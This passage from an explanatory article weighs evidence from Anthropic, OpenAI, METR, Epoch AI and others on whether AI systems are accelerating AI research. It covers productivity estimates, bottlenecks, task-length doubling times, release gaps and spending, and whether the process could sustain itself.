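AI clearly does a growing share of the work, but it is harder to say how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. OpenAI warns that its success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate.

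The gains are also uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models.

Anthropic tried to test judgement as well as execution. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how each session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the human's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% five months earlier. But these moments were selected because the human had done badly, and in 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong move, the model's suggestion was rated higher only about 20% of the time.

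In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Some outsiders were unimpressed. The computer scientist Mark Riedl made a familiar complaint about a "hype train" in Scientific American. The magazine also quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who raised the fairer doubt that progress might speed up or might simply continue.

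### Whether the process can sustain itself

The figures are most relevant to the second meaning in Sandberg's list, self-improving technology. AI tools help to make better AI tools, but an intelligence explosion would also require the premise missing from Good's argument to be true, and none of the measurements in the table tests that premise.

One difficulty is that the slowest step limits the pace of the whole process. If AI does nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes about 5.3 times as fast. If AI's part took no time at all, research would still go only ten times as fast. Research can therefore keep accelerating only if people do a shrinking share of the work. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its staff struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

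The best sign of a self-sustaining process would be results speeding up along with activity. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of ability, on which the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. But over five months of 2026, the time agents worked for each OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and some of the benefit may appear only in later models. Walsh's argument about scales also applies, since nobody knows whether a point at the top of the index represents the same gain as a point lower down.

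METR's measurements suggest a stronger acceleration. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. A single drop like this could be a step from one exponential to a faster one, as in Hanson's history of the economy. Hyperbolic growth would require the doubling time to keep falling. The three Claude models that Anthropic names as examples don't show this. Task length rose from four minutes to an hour and a half in one year, about 4.5 doublings, and then to twelve hours in the next, three doublings. Three models are too few to establish a trend either way, and METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models.

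Another test, TasteVal, measures how well models plan experiments and interpret the results. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that researchers gave 20 models eight problems in AI development and compared them with 24 human specialists. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human benchmark with less than half the computation for experiments. The models' efficiency by this measure had been doubling every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results was doubling only every 14.6 months. The test also didn't require the models to choose a problem or train a successor.

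A short series of release dates can be misleading. Shivam, citing *Forbes*, reports that Anthropic took 444 days between leading models, then 186, then 73. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that had continued, the company would have released infinitely many models within about 50 more days. Instead, the gap settled at around 60 days in 2026.

Rising spending complicates all of these comparisons. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. Progress may speed up because the company is spending more, even if each improvement is getting harder to find. To separate the effect of better AI from that of higher spending, someone would have to hold computing power and staff fixed and see whether better AI still shortened the time to the next advance.

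It also matters whether people or AI systems come up with the ideas. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan credits better algorithms with most recent gains in ability, but people may have thought of those algorithms and used AI only to try them out. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.
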